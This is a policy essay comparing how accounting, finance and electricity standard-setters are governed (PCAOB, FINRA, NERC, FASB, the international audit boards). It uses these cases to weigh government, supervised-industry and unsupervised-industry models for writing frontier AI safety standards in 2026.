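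Thomson Reuters' *Former Board Members Speak Out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB* describes a letter in which former board members opposed abolition and reminded Congress that Enron's collapse had led it to pass the 2002 law by overwhelming majorities. Several signatories had helped found the PCAOB, so they were defending their own work, but they had also seen the system it replaced.

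The idea returned in 2026 in a wider bill to restructure the SEC, which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 28 votes to 23. According to the *Section-by-Section* summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Ann Wagner, the PCAOB would close two years after the bill became law. A new office under the SEC's chief accountant would take over its standards, inspections and discipline. Listed companies would keep paying the fees that fund the work, but the SEC would set the office's budget directly.

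This would be the purest form of the direct model, since the SEC could no longer tell Congress that a separate board had written a bad standard. It would also make disagreements harder to see. When the PCAOB adopts a standard and the SEC refuses it, outsiders can find out that the two bodies disagreed. If the chief accountant's staff drafted a standard and the commissioners rejected it, the public might never see the draft. The PCAOB was still operating in November 2026, when it reorganised its enforcement division into five units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

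### Four layers in international auditing

Outside the United States, many more organizations share this kind of work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes audit standards that more than a hundred countries use in some form. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes the profession's ethics rules. Both boards used to belong to the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the profession's worldwide association, which supplied their staff and much of their money.

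The boards already had two layers of outside oversight. The Public Interest Oversight Board had reviewed their work since 2005. Above it was the Monitoring Group, made up of international bodies such as the World Bank and IOSCO, the organisation of securities regulators. The Monitoring Group still worried that the profession had, or appeared to have, too much influence over the standards, and that the boards were too slow. In July 2020 it recommended a reform that added another body, a foundation to house the two boards outside IFAC.

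IFAC maintains that the new foundation makes the system more independent, but IFAC is one of the three bodies that appoint the foundation's trustees, alongside the Monitoring Group and the Public Interest Oversight Board. The trustees elect a chair, who must be a public-interest trustee, for a three-year term. Trustees serve one-year terms and can seek reappointment, which gives them little protection, because an appointing body that dislikes a trustee's conduct soon has a chance to replace them. They also have less power than trustees in financial reporting, because the Public Interest Oversight Board has the final say over who joins the two standard-setting boards.

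| Power | PCAOB | International audit and ethics boards |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing members | SEC | Public Interest Oversight Board |
| Managing money and staff | The PCAOB, with a budget that the SEC approves | The foundation and its trustees |
| Approving standards | SEC | Each board votes; the Public Interest Oversight Board then certifies the process and the attention to the public interest |
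| Choosing the overseers | The president, with the Senate's consent | Monitoring Group, with IFAC sharing in the choice of trustees |
| Making standards binding | SEC | Each country that adopts them |

If auditors miss a large fraud because an international standard required too little of them, the board that wrote the standard can cite the oversight board's certificate, and the oversight board can reply that it doesn't draft standards. The other bodies can also disclaim responsibility, since the foundation provides staff and premises, the Monitoring Group deals mainly with the oversight board, and the national regulator adopted the standard everyone else was using. The American system has only two bodies to question, and one of them can dismiss the other's members.

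The history is also some evidence against extra layers. After 15 years with two layers, the Monitoring Group still thought the profession had too much influence, and it responded by adding a third. But the reform also took the boards' staff out of the profession's own association, which neither of the existing layers had done.

The international boards also lack an obvious alternative. The PCAOB can answer to the SEC because American law gives one agency authority over listed companies. No agency has that authority worldwide, so a board that writes standards for a hundred countries must answer to some kind of committee or to nobody. A single international standard setter for frontier AI would face the same difficulty, but a national one would not.

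### Proposals for government-written AI standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, made a detailed proposal for direct control in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for the safety frameworks that developers publish. The standards would apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

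Under the plan, each framework must deal with five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations
- autonomy, including loss of human control

The framework must explain how the developer evaluates each risk, at what point it will respond and when it will notify the government. The regulator would update the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' practice, independent research, examiners' findings and analysis by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing frontier models. ARI accepts that developers have the deepest technical knowledge but argues that "input is different from authorship".

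ARI applies the same principle to checking developers. Examiners would ask whether a developer follows its own framework and whether that framework meets the federal minimum. Private verifiers could eventually take over much of the work on the first question, under government supervision, which ARI models on the PCAOB's supervision of auditors. The government would write the standards, and it would always answer the second question itself because the answer helps determine what the next standards should require.

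Several parts of the blueprint would make responsibility easier to trace. Each developer would have to name an officer responsible for its framework. Only senior officials in named offices could order an emergency halt, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so Congress would have to judge the regulator's record at least once.

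ARI is less definite about the regulator. It would let Congress give all the functions to one authority, such as the Commerce Department, or divide them among several federal bodies. Dividing them would spread responsibility, which the rest of the plan does a good deal to avoid. If one agency wrote the standards and another tested models against them, each could blame the other after a failure.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was more specific about who should write the standards. Her framework, announced on 7 October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, MeriTalk reported. Government and independent experts would test these systems continuously. Independent auditors would verify that developers had met the federal safeguards before releasing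 a covered model, and developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need.

NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so Cantwell's plan has a short chain of command, from NIST's director to the commerce secretary to the president. But NIST is not a regulator. It would have to write standards strict enough to hold back a launch while keeping the cooperation of the developers whose models it needs to understand.

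Both plans depend on the government knowing enough to write good standards. Khan points out that it currently lacks model access, frontier methods and the developers' talent, though she thinks it could acquire them. She suggests that with only about five frontier developers to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. She also warns that a body which keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved. Public comment and published reasons would help limit that influence, but a government agency could still be captured.

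### When public authority means the president

The strongest objection to direct control in the United States is that the public authority may be a single person. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to challenge her dismissal.

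In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that protecting FTC commissioners against dismissal violates the separation of powers. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove at will the officers who exercise it for him. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners.

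The decision is slightly narrower than Gadinis's reading that every agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court decided only the FTC's case and did not fully define executive power. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors. But similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". The Court treats making binding rules about private conduct as executive power, so the decision would probably apply to a new commission that wrote compulsory AI standards.

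The ruling also affects the PCAOB, because the president can now probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, and the SEC has been able to dismiss PCAOB members at will since 2010. A president who disliked an audit standard could replace commissioners until a majority was willing to replace the board. The ruling changes little for the ARI and Cantwell plans if the Commerce Department is in charge, because presidents could already dismiss the commerce secretary at will. It mostly removes the alternative of an independent federal commission.

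*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) concludes that independence now has to come from a private non-profit board, which the president cannot dismiss. The PCAOB's history is a reason for some caution. Congress set it up as a private non-profit too, but the SEC appoints its members, and both sides in the 2010 case accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. A private board is safer if the government doesn't choose its members, but then it is harder to explain why the public should accept its authority.

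Supporters of *Slaughter* would say that control by an elected president is the point. The justices in the majority quote Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people share executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Officials answer to the president, who answers to the people. The majority thinks that an agency outside the president's control often just becomes more obedient to Congress, not independent of everyone. In a separate opinion quoted in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch called "independent" a bit of a "misnomer" for such agencies.

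This reply is convincing about who is responsible but much weaker about consequences. The SEC's changes to the PCAOB were easy to trace to the government of the day, but few people will choose a president because of a quality-control standard for auditors. Voters choose once every four years and judge everything a president has done, and a second-term president won't face them again. In Bovens's terms, voters are a forum that can impose a severe penalty but can hardly question anyone about a particular standard. Congress is better placed to ask questions, and in a parliamentary system a minister faces questions regularly and can lose office between elections.

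Events in 2026 also showed how a president can control frontier AI without a written standard. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The administration lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". The public knew whom to blame for these interventions but had no published rule to judge them by. A statute requiring the president's officials to write standards and give reasons would improve on that, even if he could dismiss all of those officials.

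ARI's blueprint would limit presidential control further by restricting how far the regulator could weaken the standards. The regulator could not remove any of the five areas of risk written into the statute, or accept a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle. A president who wanted weaker rules would have to persuade Congress to change the law. However, the regulator could still relax a technical requirement if advances in safety research justified it, and the president could dismiss the officials who decided whether the safety margin had stayed the same. The president could also leave the standards unchanged while models improved, or tell officials not to enforce them.

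The Congressional Research Service suggests other limits that *Slaughter* appears to leave open. Congress could require the Senate to confirm appointees, set a quorum or demand more than a simple majority to adopt a rule. Suppose a statute creates a five-member commission with at most three members from the president's party and requires four votes to issue or repeal a standard. The president's three appointees could not repeal a standard alone, even if he dismissed the other two members, so the existing standards would stay in force. The statute would have to fix the number at four, because a rule of two-thirds of the sitting members would let two of the remaining three decide.

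The president could get around this by nominating members of the other party who agreed with him, if the Senate would confirm them. He could also leave the seats empty. The commission would then be unable to adopt new standards, so a developer that preferred the old ones would have reason to want the seats left empty.

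## The case for an industry body, with or without a government supervisor

Thomas wants a private industry body to write the standards for frontier AI, partly because the president couldn't dismiss its board. He also argues that developers know more about their models than officials do and could write rules faster. Because developers might write rules to suit themselves, he wants a government agency to supervise the body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan an industry body without a government supervisor.

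### How supervised industry bodies work

Membership in a supervised self-regulatory organization is compulsory and, according to Thomas, the rules bind members with the force of law. A member can appeal a decision to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Congress has used this model for stockbroking, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

Membership has to be compulsory because a firm could otherwise escape an expensive rule by resigning. The agency's approval is a safeguard, and it is also legally required, because under the American private nondelegation doctrine a private body's rules can't take effect as law until the government approves them. An industry body without a supervisor can hold its members to what they agreed, but it has no power over a developer that never joined.

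FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms, is the usual model for an AI industry body. Its staff draft rules, its board approves them, and the SEC decides whether they take effect. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organization it supervises.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and ten industry governors. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent link to one. If everyone votes, the industry governors need one public governor's vote for a tie and two for a majority, so the board's independence from brokers depends on a small number of seats.

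At the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the electricity grid, teams drawn largely from the industry draft each standard. Under NERC's long-standing rules, the draft then needs two-thirds of the votes from grid owners, power generators, large customers and other registered voters, weighted so that no single segment of the industry can dominate. If it passes, NERC's Board of Trustees decides whether to adopt it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can then approve the standard or send it back, but can't rewrite it.

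Unlike the trustees in accounting, NERC's trustees vote on the standards themselves. A NERC trustee who thinks a reliability standard is too weak should vote against it. NERC's rules also let the trustees propose their own draft if the industry's ballots fail to produce a standard that FERC has ordered.

The Federal Power Act requires NERC to be independent of the owners, operators and users of the grid, though they must have fair representation in choosing its trustees. So NERC keeps the industry off its board but lets it draft standards and vote on them before the board does, whereas FINRA gives the industry a minority of the board's votes. Neither has a separate group of trustees to protect the people who decide what the rules say, so the independence of each depends on who sits on its single board.

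NERC's ballot also lets grid companies block a standard, which brokers can't do at FINRA. The trustees can refuse a standard that is too weak, but they can't adopt a strict one that the industry has voted down, except under the special procedure for FERC's orders. This would be a serious problem in AI because there are so few developers. If five developers had equal votes and a draft needed two-thirds, any two of them could block it.

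### Thomas's design for an AI body

Thomas's July 2026 design is closer to FINRA than to NERC, because developers would not vote on drafts. Any company maintaining a model above ARI's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join, regardless of what it had spent on training. The supervising agency would set and update the threshold, because existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote on them.

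Technical staff, helped by people on loan from the developers, would write the rules, and the board would approve them. The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors, although Thomas accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat at first. He thinks elections would make it harder for one firm to push rules that mainly hurt its rivals. A margin of three would remove the risk of a tie, but industry would still have a majority if two independent governors sided with it.

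The independent governors would go through several stages of approval:

1. A nominating committee with an independent majority sends candidates to the full board.
2. A candidate needs the support of a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independent governors.
3. The supervising agency may veto a successful candidate, but it doesn't have to confirm anyone.

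This last rule partly addresses the problem of empty seats, because the agency could keep a seat empty only by openly rejecting people. The first independent governors would have no sitting colleagues to approve them, so the statute would either name them or set up a selection committee with representatives of industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics.

Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Only the board could remove them, so a developer couldn't recall a governor over a vote it disliked.

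Thomas wants both groups to approve candidates so that industry respects the independent governors. But this gives the industry governors a veto over the people who are supposed to outvote them. Suppose the board has FINRA's 12 independent and ten industry governors, all on five-year terms, and two independent seats come up for renewal in each of the first two years. Six industry governors could reject every candidate. If governors must leave when their terms end, and developers keep filling the industry seats, the two groups would be equal in size after one year, and industry would have a majority of ten to eight after two.

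The industry governors could then remove the remaining independent governors. Thomas lets the board remove governors without requiring misconduct or more than a simple majority. An agency friendly to the developers could help the industry governors by vetoing independent candidates.

A statute could close this gap by letting governors stay in office until their successors are approved. That would give independent governors a reason to reject good successors so they could keep their seats, so a selection committee might have to fill any seat disputed for more than a few months. Removing a governor should also require a finding of misconduct or a large majority. These are small changes to Thomas's plan, but without them, a board that starts with an independent majority could lose it within two years.

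The agency's veto also brings officials closer to the content of standards than the Monitoring Board's veto over trustees does, because the agency could reject governors, who vote on AI standards.

#### The deadline and the fallback rule

Thomas expects an industry body left to itself to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He notes that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. He therefore proposes an agency that combines FERC's power to order a standard with the SEC's power to change one. The agency could request a rule on a particular topic by a deadline set in the statute, and could issue its own rule if the body failed to respond adequately. Developers would probably rather write the rule themselves than leave it to officials.

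The threat works only if developers believe officials can and will carry it out. Thomas would therefore build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models and coordinates with other agencies. The supervisor would stay in the Commerce Department but be separate from NIST. He rejects the SEC, which has the most expertise in supervising SROs, because it has none in testing models for cyber or biological threats.

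Building technical expertise in the agency makes its threat to write the rules itself credible, though it also weakens the argument that only industry has the knowledge to write them. But expertise doesn't make an administration willing to use that threat as intended. If it preferred to have no rule, it could decline to request one. If it wanted a different rule, it could call an adequate response inadequate and replace it with its own text.

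Thomas would try to prevent that by limiting the agency's edits to subjects listed in the statute. The agency would also have to seek public comment on its requests, give reasons for its rules and defend them in court. These limits help, but every rule would still need approval from an agency that answers to the president. His board would therefore protect the first draft from political control much better than it would protect the final standard.

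#### Could a direct regulator do the same?

The body would also enforce its rules, and its enforcement staff would be separate from the staff who design the tests. Models, including those that developers use only internally, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. Safety officers from each developer would form a committee with direct access to the board, an idea Thomas takes from NERC. The body could require the people who sign off evaluations to hold a licence, and fear of losing it might make them hesitate to approve a weak test.

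Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same advantages by letting it take money from industry, pay high salaries and put industry experts on its technical committees. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. In his view, Congress has never been willing to give an ordinary regulator these freedoms, but it has repeatedly given them to SROs.

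The PCAOB is a partial counterexample. Congress set it up outside the civil service and funded it from fees on companies and brokers, but audit firms don't elect any of its board members. So Congress can provide flexible pay and steady funding without letting the regulated firms choose part of the board. But the PCAOB lacks Thomas's main advantage, since the SEC can dismiss its members at will.

### What the other supervised plans leave open

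Hassabis proposed a FINRA-style body on 14 July 2026, while he was running Google DeepMind. Most of its board would be independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs Google DeepMind.

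At first, the largest developers would voluntarily share their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Startups and academic systems would be exempt. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly expressed support, and Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

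Hassabis and Thomas disagree about who should sit on the board. Thomas thinks independent governors need good judgement and experience of challenging powerful people more than scientific eminence. A board of experts would be harder for its staff to mislead, but there may be few people who understand frontier models and have no ties to a developer. Hassabis would also give the government seats on the board, which could let a president influence decisions from inside even if he couldn't remove the independent members.

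Google's framework, published in June, also proposed a body with FINRA's structure, called "FARO". In the long run, it would rely on international agreement to deal with foreign models. Each country would test its own companies' models and recognise approvals from the others.

The public knows the Treasury's plan mainly from press reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop it, and in July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Thomas, relying on Bloomberg, says the new body would report to the SEC, but Gadinis says it would report to a Treasury official. The difference matters because the SEC has long experience of supervising an SRO, while a single official could change course without having to persuade a commission.

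| Plan | What it settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Majority of independent experts, testing for up to 30 days, voluntary at first | How an American body would make Chinese developers submit models |
| Google | FINRA's structure, and mutual recognition between countries in the long run | Who checks compliance, and what happens when a developer contests a result |
| Treasury | FINRA's structure, with a federal supervisor | Who the supervisor is, since accounts differ, and how enforcement would work |

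Thomas complains that none of these plans explains who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer broke a rule. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in their Council on Foreign Relations piece, add that it is unclear whether the body would have guaranteed access to models or need each developer's permission. Even a board with an independent majority can't do much if developers can refuse to show it their models.

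Not every developer wanted an SRO. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a federal agency that could block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for a lasting American framework and a stronger CAISI. But by September both companies were planning an industry body with Google.

### A standards authority without a supervisor

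The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a joint standards body before Amodei called on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after his call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

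Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays The Information's explanation that the plan stalled because a draft White House executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. So the companies seem to have dropped the supervisor because they couldn't get one, not because they had decided supervision was a bad idea.

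Reports say the Standards Authority for Frontier AI could set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and could certify outside auditors. ETV Bharat adds that it would turn the founders' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks, and that the founders were still considering whether it should test models itself.

The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, as another candidate. Either could help persuade officials in Washington to listen to the authority. But outsiders can't tell from a chief executive's standing there who could dismiss that person for proposing an expensive standard. As of early December 2026, the companies appeared not to have announced a launch, a board or a charter.

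The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit established in 2023, is overseen by an operating board of its members' representatives, according to *Our mission*. This is a reasonable way to run a group that shares research. But if the new authority copied this structure, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would directly control the body that wrote their standards.

The companies could instead copy Thomas's independent majority without waiting for Congress. They could give the independent governors long terms, promise several years of funding in advance, and bind themselves by contract to follow the board's decisions. The main weakness would be that companies could still leave. A company facing a rule that might delay a major launch by three months could weigh that delay against the embarrassment of resigning. A board that expected it to resign would have a reason to soften the rule before anyone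 made a threat.

NERC's early history is evidence that voluntary standards are not enough in a dangerous industry. Grid companies followed its standards voluntarily for decades. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' task force found that companies had violated NERC's standards and recommended making them mandatory, with penalties. Congress did so in 2005 and gave FERC the power to approve them. The industry had kept its expertise throughout, but before 2005 nobody could legally penalize companies for ignoring the standards.

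Competition law is another difficulty. A joint rule on when models can be released could help public safety, but it could also let large developers slow down their rivals. Thomas suggests two ways to protect coordination on safety, both of which would involve the government. He says a statute for an SRO should exempt such coordination from antitrust law. He thinks that, before Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with similar protection.

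### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September also relies on companies to develop safety standards and best practices together, through regular meetings, but it doesn't set up a body to write them. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

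Meta signed the accord, although Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The wording may have made signing easier for him. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Regular meetings are a much looser commitment than membership of a body that can outvote Meta. If the six companies can only act when they all agree, the most reluctant of them will decide how strict the standards are.

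CNA reports that at the 3 December meeting, the companies said they aimed to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The "minimum internal standards" due by the same date could be one shared standard or six separate ones. An auditor could check a company against either, but customers could compare two companies' results only if the standard were shared.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text raises the possibility of turning its steps into law. The administration has not been keen to do so. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented working with AI companies as preferable to regulating them. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that a new federal task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks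 and opportunities, so the administration could still change its approach.

The National Law Review says there is no legal consequence for breaking the accord's voluntary commitments. The Cato Institute, which likes the accord's flexibility, thinks there might be one, because the FTC could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The FTC has already opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

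This would give the companies some reason to keep their word, but it would be a poor way to enforce a standard. The FTC could fairly easily show that a company had never hired an auditor, but it would have more trouble showing that the company's controls weren't "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word. Cato itself asks which agency would decide. A standard should also encourage companies to make specific promises, and here a company could reduce its legal risk by making vaguer ones.

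Cato also points out that smaller developers have no say in rules that may later govern them. Some had already complained about this kind of exclusion in August, when the White House met the largest companies and kept the resulting rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). FTC chairman Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. Thomas's elected industry seats would give smaller frontier developers a vote, though their larger rivals could still outvote them.

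Some of the same companies have also made promises elsewhere. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other AI companies joined six governments in a declaration that includes a pledge to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign. A developer with three sets of voluntary commitments can give priority to the least demanding one unless some authority has the power to decide which one applies.

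### Whether an independent majority is enough

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but question whether it would stay independent. In their Council on Foreign Relations piece, they describe concerns about "composition drift", in which public members of a board can acquire new conflicts of interest and the board can move away from public priorities, even though the official count of public and industry seats hasn't changed.

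On a board with 12 public members and ten from industry, industry can win a vote if two public members side with it. Checking candidates' business ties before appointment won't catch a conflict that arises in the third year of a term. The body could check every governor again each year, but under Thomas's plan only the board could remove a governor who failed, so governors would be judging colleagues whose votes they might need. An outside group with no vote on standards would be better placed to judge them, and this is one useful job that a trustee layer could do for an SRO.

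Critics of self-regulation object to the make-up of the board, but they also think that even an honest industry body would lack the authority to decide what risks everyone else should bear. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI. Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding international government oversight to replace it, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

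This objection is much stronger against the planned Standards Authority than against Thomas's body. That body's government supervisor could reject a lenient rule and replace it, and voters could at least blame the president who appointed the supervisor. But American supervision might not satisfy other governments. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist treating an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. Google's plan for mutual recognition depends on those governments trusting the American tests.

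Defenders of an industry body reply that the alternatives would be slow and badly informed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy partly support them, saying that the people able to test frontier models have become concentrated in the private sector. The National Law Review adds that detailed government rules could quickly become obsolete. If a new kind of cyberattack appeared next month, developers' engineers would probably understand it before most officials. An industry body could use that knowledge by borrowing staff from several developers, while its board kept the final decision.

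Developers with the expertise to write a good standard quickly may not want to. Thomas's own prediction that an SRO would write its rules and stop is a strong argument against the unsupervised version, which has nobody to set a deadline. Industry authorship can also be slow. When a draft NERC standard fails its ballot, the industry may have to revise it and vote again. An unsupervised body's clearest advantage is that it can begin without a statute, which has some value while Congress hasn't passed one.

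Guaranteed access to models is another reason to prefer government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy complain that outside testers currently see models at each company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. A statute could require every developer to open its models to the standard setter. The planned authority could get that access from its three founders by contract, but it would need consent from Meta or xAI to see their models.

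A supervised body would still need to protect what it learns. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a major target for spies. Secrecy could help keep dangerous findings from getting out, but too much of it could turn the body into an arm of the intelligence agencies. FINRA has never had to deal with this problem, so its board structure offers little guidance on how public governors could judge a standard when they aren't allowed to see all the evidence.

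As a remedy, they propose separating the writing of safety specifications, the building of testing tools, and the evaluation of models, with different structures and funding for each. Thomas would separate the staff who design tests from the staff who enforce the rules, but both would answer to the same board. His arrangement makes it easier to change a rule soon after an inspection exposes a gap, but the board that approved a weak rule would also oversee the people looking for evidence that it was weak.

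## Whether trustees have stopped political interference

The case for trustees assumes that outsiders mostly influence a standard setter through appointments and money, which trustees can control. Accounting provides many cases for testing this assumption. The historian Stephen Zeff's *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (2025) discusses 35 instances since the 1940s in which companies, trade associations or governments pressed a standard setter not to issue a standard, usually with an open or implied threat. In recent decades, American critics have increasingly taken their complaints to members of Congress. Congress can change the law that gives accounting standards their force, even though it appoints no trustees and pays no board members.

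### The retreat on stock options in 1994

A stock option lets an employee buy the company's shares later at a price fixed now. Under a 1972 rule, a company that fixed the price at or above the current market price usually recorded no cost, however valuable the option was. Young technology companies relied heavily on options to pay their staff. In June 1993 the FASB proposed that companies deduct the estimated value of options from their profits, after three years of only disclosing it in the notes to their accounts.

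According to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*, more than 500 letters arrived before the FASB had issued its stock option proposal. The six largest accounting firms sent a joint letter of concern, and a memo for a Silicon Valley rally in March 1994 blamed "7 FASB Bureaucrats". Senator Joe Lieberman introduced a bill on stock options the same month as the proposal. McCormick (1993) quotes him as conceding that the FASB's approach "may be defensible" as abstract accounting theory, though he considered it unnecessary and unusually disruptive. In November 1993, he called on the SEC to stop the project, in a statement whose heading called the FASB's process a sham (Office of Senator Joe Lieberman, *Senator Lieberman Calls for SEC Action on Stock Options*, 1993).

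On 3 May 1994 the Senate voted on two resolutions. One urged the FASB to keep the existing treatment of stock options, and it passed by 88 votes to 9 (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*). Lieberman's original text for it, *Amendment No. 1668* (1994), warned of "grave economic consequences" for new industries. The other, from Senator Carl Levin, stated that Congress should not impair the FASB's objectivity "by legislating accounting rules", and it passed by 94 to 2 (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 97*, 1994). At least 82 senators voted for both. Neither resolution was binding, but the first gave the FASB a good indication of how a binding bill might fare.

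Ten days later the FASB's chairman, Dennis Beresford (1994), replied to Levin that the board had "neither the mandate nor the competence" to decide whether the predicted economic effects would happen. He wrote that its job was to make financial reports credible, and that withholding a cost from investors wouldn't make it go away. He quoted recent letters to senators in which the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had defended neutral standards.

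Levitt's support did not last, and he advised the FASB not to jeopardise its future by requiring companies to deduct the cost, according to the SEC Historical Society. In December the FASB voted to encourage the deduction but not require it, and board members acknowledged yielding to political pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1994). Companies that kept the old method had to disclose what their profits would have been under the new one.

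In the final standard, *Accounting for Stock-Based Compensation* (1995), the FASB wrote that it still believed the cost of this compensation belonged in the income statement. It said it had chosen disclosure "to bring closure to the divisive debate", not because it thought disclosure was the best accounting, and that the debate had come to threaten the future of private standard setting.

The trustees have no part in the SEC Historical Society's account of the retreat. They were badly placed to lead a defence. In November 1993 the FASB told the SEC that its trustees were mostly senior executives from business and accounting firms, the two groups behind much of the opposition. More importantly, the opponents could ask Congress to order the SEC to reject the standard, so they didn't need to replace a board member or cut the budget. Trustees could only have argued against such an order.

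But the structure may have protected the board's candor, which is less visible. Beresford remained chairman until 1997, and the board openly stated in its published standard that politics had prevented a better one. If politicians could have dismissed the board's members, they might have said instead that they had changed their minds about the accounting.

### The regulator and the trustees in 1996

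Companies made the next attempt to restrain the FASB, this time directing it at the trustees. In November 1995 a group of corporate finance executives sent the trustees' president ten recommendations at his request. The group was part of the Financial Executives Institute (1995), an association that nominated trustees, but the institute had not formally adopted the group's views.

The executives wanted to cut the FASB from seven full-time members to five part-time ones, each serving a single three-year term. A standard would need four votes out of five. An outside committee of up to ten people would decide which projects the board could start, and all existing projects would stop while the changes were made. The executives presented these changes as efficiency measures, and the FASB was certainly slow, but the changes would have let two members block any standard and let the outside committee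 keep a subject from reaching the board.

Levitt thought the trustees had failed to defend the FASB. On 22 April 1996 he asked for a majority of trustees with strong records of public service and no conflicts of interest (Levitt, 1996). He also wanted the SEC to approve appointments. He wrote that if the trustees did not respond promptly, the SEC might pursue a "direct solution" by amending Accounting Series Release 150, the policy under which it recognised the FASB's standards.

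The trustees refused. J. Michael Cook (1996), who by then led them, replied on 20 May that Levitt's suggestions would together give the SEC control of the foundation and take standard setting out of the private sector. He also pointed out that the trustees had rejected giving an outside organisation control of the FASB's agenda. The trustees had therefore blocked the executives' most dangerous proposal. The next day Levitt (1996) welcomed their response to the executives but warned that the SEC would take "whatever steps necessary" to carry out its legal duties.

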